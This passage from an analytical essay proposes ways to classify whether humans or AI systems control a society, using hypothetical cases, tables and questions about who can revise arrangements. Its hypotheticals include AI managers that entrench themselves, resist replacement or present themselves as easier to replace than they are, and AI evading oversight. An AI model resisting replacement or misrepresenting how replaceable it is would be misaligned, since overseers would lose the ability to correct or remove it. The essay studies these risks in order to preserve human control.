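The best support for this rule comes from a failure-mode analysis, a study of the steps by which something could go wrong and the barriers that would have to fail. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes permanent disempowerment from human extinction and the irreversible collapse of civilisation. It counts surviving humans as permanently disempowered only if they have lost both meaningful influence over civilisation's direction and any realistic means of restoring it. Delegating decisions, depending on AI systems or temporarily losing control isn't enough. People have influence if their institutions let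 them shape the important goals, challenge decisions and revise the arrangements under which AI systems work, even if they don't supervise every action. They can lose this influence and still hold formal authority.

By this definition, people in the replaceable version have delegated a great deal but are not disempowered. People in the entrenched version have lost much of their influence over the economy, though not over the laws. Whether the loss is permanent depends on what else they could do, such as financing new firms outside the forty or buying from abroad. If they had a realistic way to regain their influence, the loss would not be permanent, even if recovery took twenty years. In discussing the collapse of civilisation, Sienicki and Sienicki point out that failing to recover by some date doesn't prove that recovery is impossible. The same must hold for disempowerment, so a society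 could be disempowered for generations without anyone being able to say confidently that its condition was permanent.

Accountants already use a version of this rule. The international standard IFRS 10 sets out when one business controls another and must therefore include it in its accounts. Accountants have to distinguish a principal, who has control, from an agent, who only exercises it on the principal's behalf. According to PKF's *IFRS 10 consolidated financial statements snapshot*, they normally weigh the scope of the decision-maker's authority, its pay, the rights of other parties, and its other returns from the business. But if a single party has a substantive right to remove the decision-maker without cause, the decision-maker is an agent and accountants don't need to weigh these factors. A right is substantive only if its holder could use it in practice. The AI managers in the replaceable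 version would therefore be agents, however much they decide. In the entrenched version, accountants would have to weigh those four factors to classify them.

The comparison is imperfect because, under IFRS 10, a party controls a business only if it both directs the business and stands to gain or lose from it. An AI manager that kept none of the income would not meet the second condition, even if nobody could remove it and it ran the firm for its own purposes.

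Classifying cases by who has the power of revision is not useful for Case C, where humans and AI systems hold separate territories. Each side decides everything within its own territory, but neither can revise the division because neither can move the border alone. The rule can also mislead when ending an arrangement would be ruinous. If humans could remove an AI grid operator only by leaving hospitals without power for a month, they could end the arrangement but would hardly ever do so.

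### A separate class for mixtures

With a "mixed" class, people don't have to force a case onto one side. *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026), a study of 250,000 conversations, uses a similar class for single tasks. Its five-step scale runs from tasks that the AI handles alone to tasks that need continuous human involvement, with "equal partnership" in the middle. Without that middle step, the researchers would have to place every evenly shared task closer to one end.

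The definition of that middle step also shows how such a class can be badly defined. It requires the human and the AI to be equal partners and to do better together than either would alone. An equal partnership that produced poor work would have no obvious place on the scale, because the definition mixes who decides with how well things turn out.

For whole societies, the bigger problem is that nearly all of them would count as mixed. The label would cover both a country where AI systems control only the street lights and one where humans control only the museums. It would also cover all four reference cases, including both versions of Case A.

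Mixtures can also affect people's abilities in different ways. Chin and colleagues cite research on management consultants that found three ways of working with AI. Consultants who worked with it at every stage, questioning and checking its output, became better at using AI. Those who gave it selected subtasks and kept the judgement for themselves improved in their own field. Those who handed over both the analysis and the judgement gained neither kind of skill. All three are mixtures, but the last group would presumably be the least ready to take the work back.

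### A table instead of a label

Control depends on who holds it and at what level, so a table can record it better than a single word can. Chin and colleagues suggest studying how AI might affect human control in seven domains, a list taken from an earlier paper on governments that hand over power to deal with a crisis and create a bigger one. These domains make a reasonable first set of rows. For Case A, the rows look like this.

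| Domain | Who decides ordinary cases | Who could replace them, replaceable version | Who could replace them, entrenched version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technological | AI managers | Parliament | Only the AI managers |
| Political | Parliament | Voters | Voters |
| Legal | Human judges | Parliament | Parliament |
| Treasury | Human ministers | Parliament | Parliament |
| Market | AI managers | Parliament | Only the AI managers |
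| Scientific | AI managers, who run the laboratories | Parliament | Only the AI managers |
| Moral | Families, schools and churches | Nobody in particular | Nobody in particular |

The table shows that the two versions differ in three domains, and that the difference is in who could replace the managers, not in who decides.

The seven domains suit the other cases less well. Their names don't make clear where the police, the army or the power grid belong, so Case B would need a separate row for the grid. Case C would need a whole table for each territory. In Case D, where humans and AI systems sit on one council, all seven rows would read "the council", which would not show who wins the votes. The list works best as a checklist for arrangements that divide control by subject.

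Two countries with identical tables could also be in very different positions. Suppose the treasury, courts and parliament run on computers owned by the AI-run firms in one country and by the state in the other. Only in the first country could the firms shut down the state.

### Six questions, in order

Much of what is useful in the five rules fits into six questions.

1. Which domains are there? People should settle this before they ask who controls them, and should include whatever lies between the parties, such as trade across a border.
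2. Who decides ordinary cases in each domain? The answer is whoever really settles them, which may not be whoever signs.
3. Who prevails in a dispute? The outcome of the last serious disagreement is better evidence than the rulebook.
4. Who can change the arrangement, how quickly, and at what cost?
5. Which domain could starve or stop another, and for how long?
6. Do the AI systems act as one party, and do the humans?

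The order matters because it is hard to say who prevails in a domain before deciding what the domain is, or whether anyone can change an arrangement before knowing what the arrangement is. The question about acting as one party comes last because its answer can overturn the earlier answers. The reference cases below follow the same order.

| Question | A, replaceable | A, entrenched | B, chartered grid | C, territories | D, council |
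|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domains | State and firms | State and firms | The grid and everything else | Two territories and what crosses the border | The council's agenda |
| Ordinary cases | Parliament for the state, AI managers for the firms | The same | AI operator for the grid, humans elsewhere | Each side at home | Any majority |
| Disputes | Parliament | Parliament, while the firms obey its laws | The authority, after the first hours | Neither side | Any majority |
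| Changing the arrangement | Parliament | The AI managers, for the firms | The authority, if it has a substitute | Both sides together | Any majority, unless the rules require more |
| Starving or stopping | Firms could withhold taxes for about a week | Firms could withhold taxes indefinitely | The grid could stop everything else | Either side, if the other relies on its exports | Whoever carries out the council's decisions |
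| One party? | AI managers, if they all run on one model | AI managers, at least when choosing successors | The operator, but perhaps not the public | Depends on how many AI powers there are | Humans, and two AI blocs that may agree |

In the replaceable version of Case A, the classification depends on the last row. If the forty managers and all the available substitutes are copies of one model, parliament can dismiss a manager but can only replace it with another copy. The country is then much closer to the entrenched version than its laws suggest. In Case D, if the two AI blocs always agree, "any majority" means the AI members in every row where it appears.

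The human side needs the same scrutiny, since parliament may answer to a few shareholders instead of the voters. Sienicki and Sienicki admit that their measure of human influence, a number between 0 and 1, does not show how that influence is distributed among people.

### Where the rules agree

The answers are enough to apply the three rules that produce a winner. The table below assumes that the firms' decisions in Case A matter more than parliament's laws, and that the two AI blocs in Case D sometimes disagree.

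| Case | Most decisions | Domain the others depend on | Power of revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, replaceable | AI systems | AI systems | Humans |
| A, entrenched | AI systems | AI systems | AI systems, over the firms |
| B, with a working substitute | Humans | AI systems | Humans |
| B, without one | Humans | AI systems | AI systems, in practice |
| C | The larger territory | Neither, unless one relies on the other | Neither alone |
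| D | Neither | No answer, since there is one domain | Neither alone |

All three rules agree only on the entrenched version of Case A. The label "AI control of the economy" seems safe there. The evidence doesn't support calling the whole country AI-controlled, because voters still choose the parliament and the firms still obey it.

The disagreements can also inform policy. When other domains depend on AI systems but humans hold the power of revision, as in Case B with a substitute, humans can still take back what they rely on, so the sensible policy is to maintain the substitute. When AI systems hold the power of revision over something that other domains depend on, it may be too late for that policy, even if humans still make most of the decisions.

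### Must humans always keep control?

The meaning of Andy Burnham's principle that "humans must always retain control over AI systems" depends on the rule used to classify control. If control meant making most decisions, Google's cooling system would have broken the principle in 2018. The Prime Minister's Office gives a better reading in its first guardrail, which requires that people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in. This is roughly the power of revision, plus enough information to know when to use it.

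On this reading, the entrenched version of Case A fails. The replaceable version passes if parliament can judge the managers by something other than the managers' own reports. A chartered grid passes if the authority has a working substitute and engineers who can spot trouble, and otherwise fails, whatever the charter says.

A mixed council fails if the AI blocs can outvote the humans. A veto would let the humans block new decisions, but to step in they would also need the power to stop AI members from carrying out earlier ones. With both powers, the humans would have the last word on everything, and the council would share control only as long as the humans allowed it.

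Case C fails outright. If AI systems govern a desert where humans can't intervene, humans have not kept control over those systems, even if nothing that happens there ever affects humans. Humans would keep control only if they could overrule the AI territory, which would make it a chartered zone.

The principle therefore lets humans delegate almost anything, but it rules out any division of control that AI systems could defend against humans. This conflicts with the bargain that Salib and Goldstein recommend, in which humans and AI systems keep the peace because each side can rely on its rights. AI systems would have little reason to rely on rights that humans could withdraw at will. A government that insisted on keeping control permanently would struggle to offer AI systems a credible deal.

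In another way, the principle is too easy to meet. A country where five people commanded all the AI systems would satisfy it, because those five are human. Burnham also said that AI's future "must be shaped by elected governments serving the public", which would exclude such a country, but that requirement isn't part of the principle he asked nations to rally behind.

The first guardrail, the demand that AI should do what people want, also protects against active loss of control better than passive loss. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) takes this distinction from the International AI Safety Report. In active loss, AI systems behave in ways that get around or oppose human oversight. In passive loss, people hand over important decisions because they trust AI systems or feel pressure from competitors, until the decisions are too complex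 or opaque for anyone to oversee. The guardrail is aimed mainly at active loss. It offers less protection against passive loss because AI systems could do what everybody wanted for years while people's ability to step in declined.

It is also unclear whether anyone could certify that a mixture meets the standard. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), Britain's AI Security Institute said that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems. The institute is due to publish details of new international standards before the G20 meeting in Miami. The standards would be much easier to apply if they specified who must be able to step in, how quickly, and at what cost.

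### Testing a power that nobody has used

The most serious objection to relying on the power of revision is that nobody can observe it until somebody uses it. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that human control may decline so subtly that nobody notices until humans have given up their authority.

A few organisations have used their power to take work back from AI systems. Chin and colleagues describe how the payments company Klarna slowed its hiring after reporting that an AI system did the work of 700 customer-service agents. Service then got much worse, especially on unusual cases, and the company promised to hire people again. It could do so partly because there were still people to hire. A country that had let AI systems run its grid for thirty years might not have people to hire.

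Chin and colleagues recommend giving AI systems responsibility in small, reversible steps, so that an organisation can promote, demote or fire them as it would an employee. Taking responsibility back would also test whether the organisation can do so. Inspectors could check some abilities in advance. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026) uses the term "version sovereignty" for a state's control over which model it runs, when to upgrade it, and whether to replace it or go back to an older one. A ministry could test that control during a quiet period.

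Small tests may prove little about a large change. If engineers can replace one AI manager a week, replacing all forty would take most of a year. An AI manager might also accept losing one firm but resist losing all forty.

Suppose parliament is 50% confident that it could replace the managers, and that a replaceable system would pass every drill. Parliament then runs ten successful drills. If an entrenched system would pass each drill 80% of the time, parliament should now be about 90% confident. If an entrenched system would pass 95% of the time, parliament should be only about 63% confident. Drills are therefore most informative when they threaten something that the AI managers would want to keep.

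### Choosing the rows

The choice of domains can determine how a case is classified. In the table for Case A, humans decide ordinary cases in four of the seven domains. If the market were split into food, energy, housing, transport and finance, humans would decide ordinary cases in four of eleven. The same country could then be described as under AI control rather than human control.

The rows can also be parts of a single decision. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* divides a decision that AI supports into six things a state might control: the kinds of output that may inform an action, the routing of tasks, the version of the model, the limits on its use, the records, and the final approval. A general who approves every strike while a foreign supplier determines the rest controls only one of the six, but would appear to control everything in a table with a single row for the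 army. A state can also rely heavily on foreign models and still control all six.

This objection rules out counting rows, but it is weaker against the later questions. Splitting the market into five rows doesn't change who can replace its managers or whether those managers could cut off the state's tax revenue. Two people with opposing interests could also draw up the rows separately and keep only the conclusions that hold in both tables. They would probably still disagree about some things, such as whether morality is a domain.

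### Forecasts, laws and other uses

A table is awkward for forecasters, who need questions that somebody can settle on a fixed date. They can't settle "Will control be mixed in 2040?", but they can draw a better question from a single cell, such as whether, on 1 January 2040, the government could replace the operator of the national grid within thirty days without a blackout. Forecasters would need several such questions and shouldn't average the answers, because losing the power to replace one vital operator could matter more than keeping the power to replace ten minor ones.

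Lawyers need thresholds, but they already work with assessments that have many parts. Chin and colleagues describe how, since the 2008 crisis, financial regulators have sorted the world's most important banks into five buckets according to their importance to the global financial system. Banks in higher buckets must hold more capital, and regulators keep the top bucket empty to deter banks from growing into it. Chin and colleagues suggest that society might similarly impose greater obligations on more important AI companies.

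The same method could apply to AI operators. Regulators could sort them by how long it would take to replace them and how many other domains would stop in the meantime. An operator that nobody could replace would belong in the bucket that regulators want to keep empty. Companies near a legal threshold try to look as if they fall on the favourable side of it, and AI operators would likewise try to look easier to replace than they were. Regulators would therefore have to run the drills themselves.

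Which rule to use depends on the job. Statisticians tracking change from year to year should count decisions, using a fixed list and fixed weights. Emergency planners should look for the domain that the others depend on, because they have to know what to protect first. A parliament voting on a charter, or negotiators drafting a treaty, should ask who will be able to revise it afterwards. The same test suits anyone warning of permanent disempowerment, as long as they look for every realistic way to regain power. Survey designers should offer a mixed class, so that people who want a shared council can say so, and then ask what kind of mixture they mean. The full table suits people designing an arrangement, since they need to see which cell to change.

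Journalists often have room for only one word. The best basis for choosing it is probably who has the power to revise the arrangement. Where neither side can do so alone, "divided" or "shared" would be more accurate than "human" or "AI".
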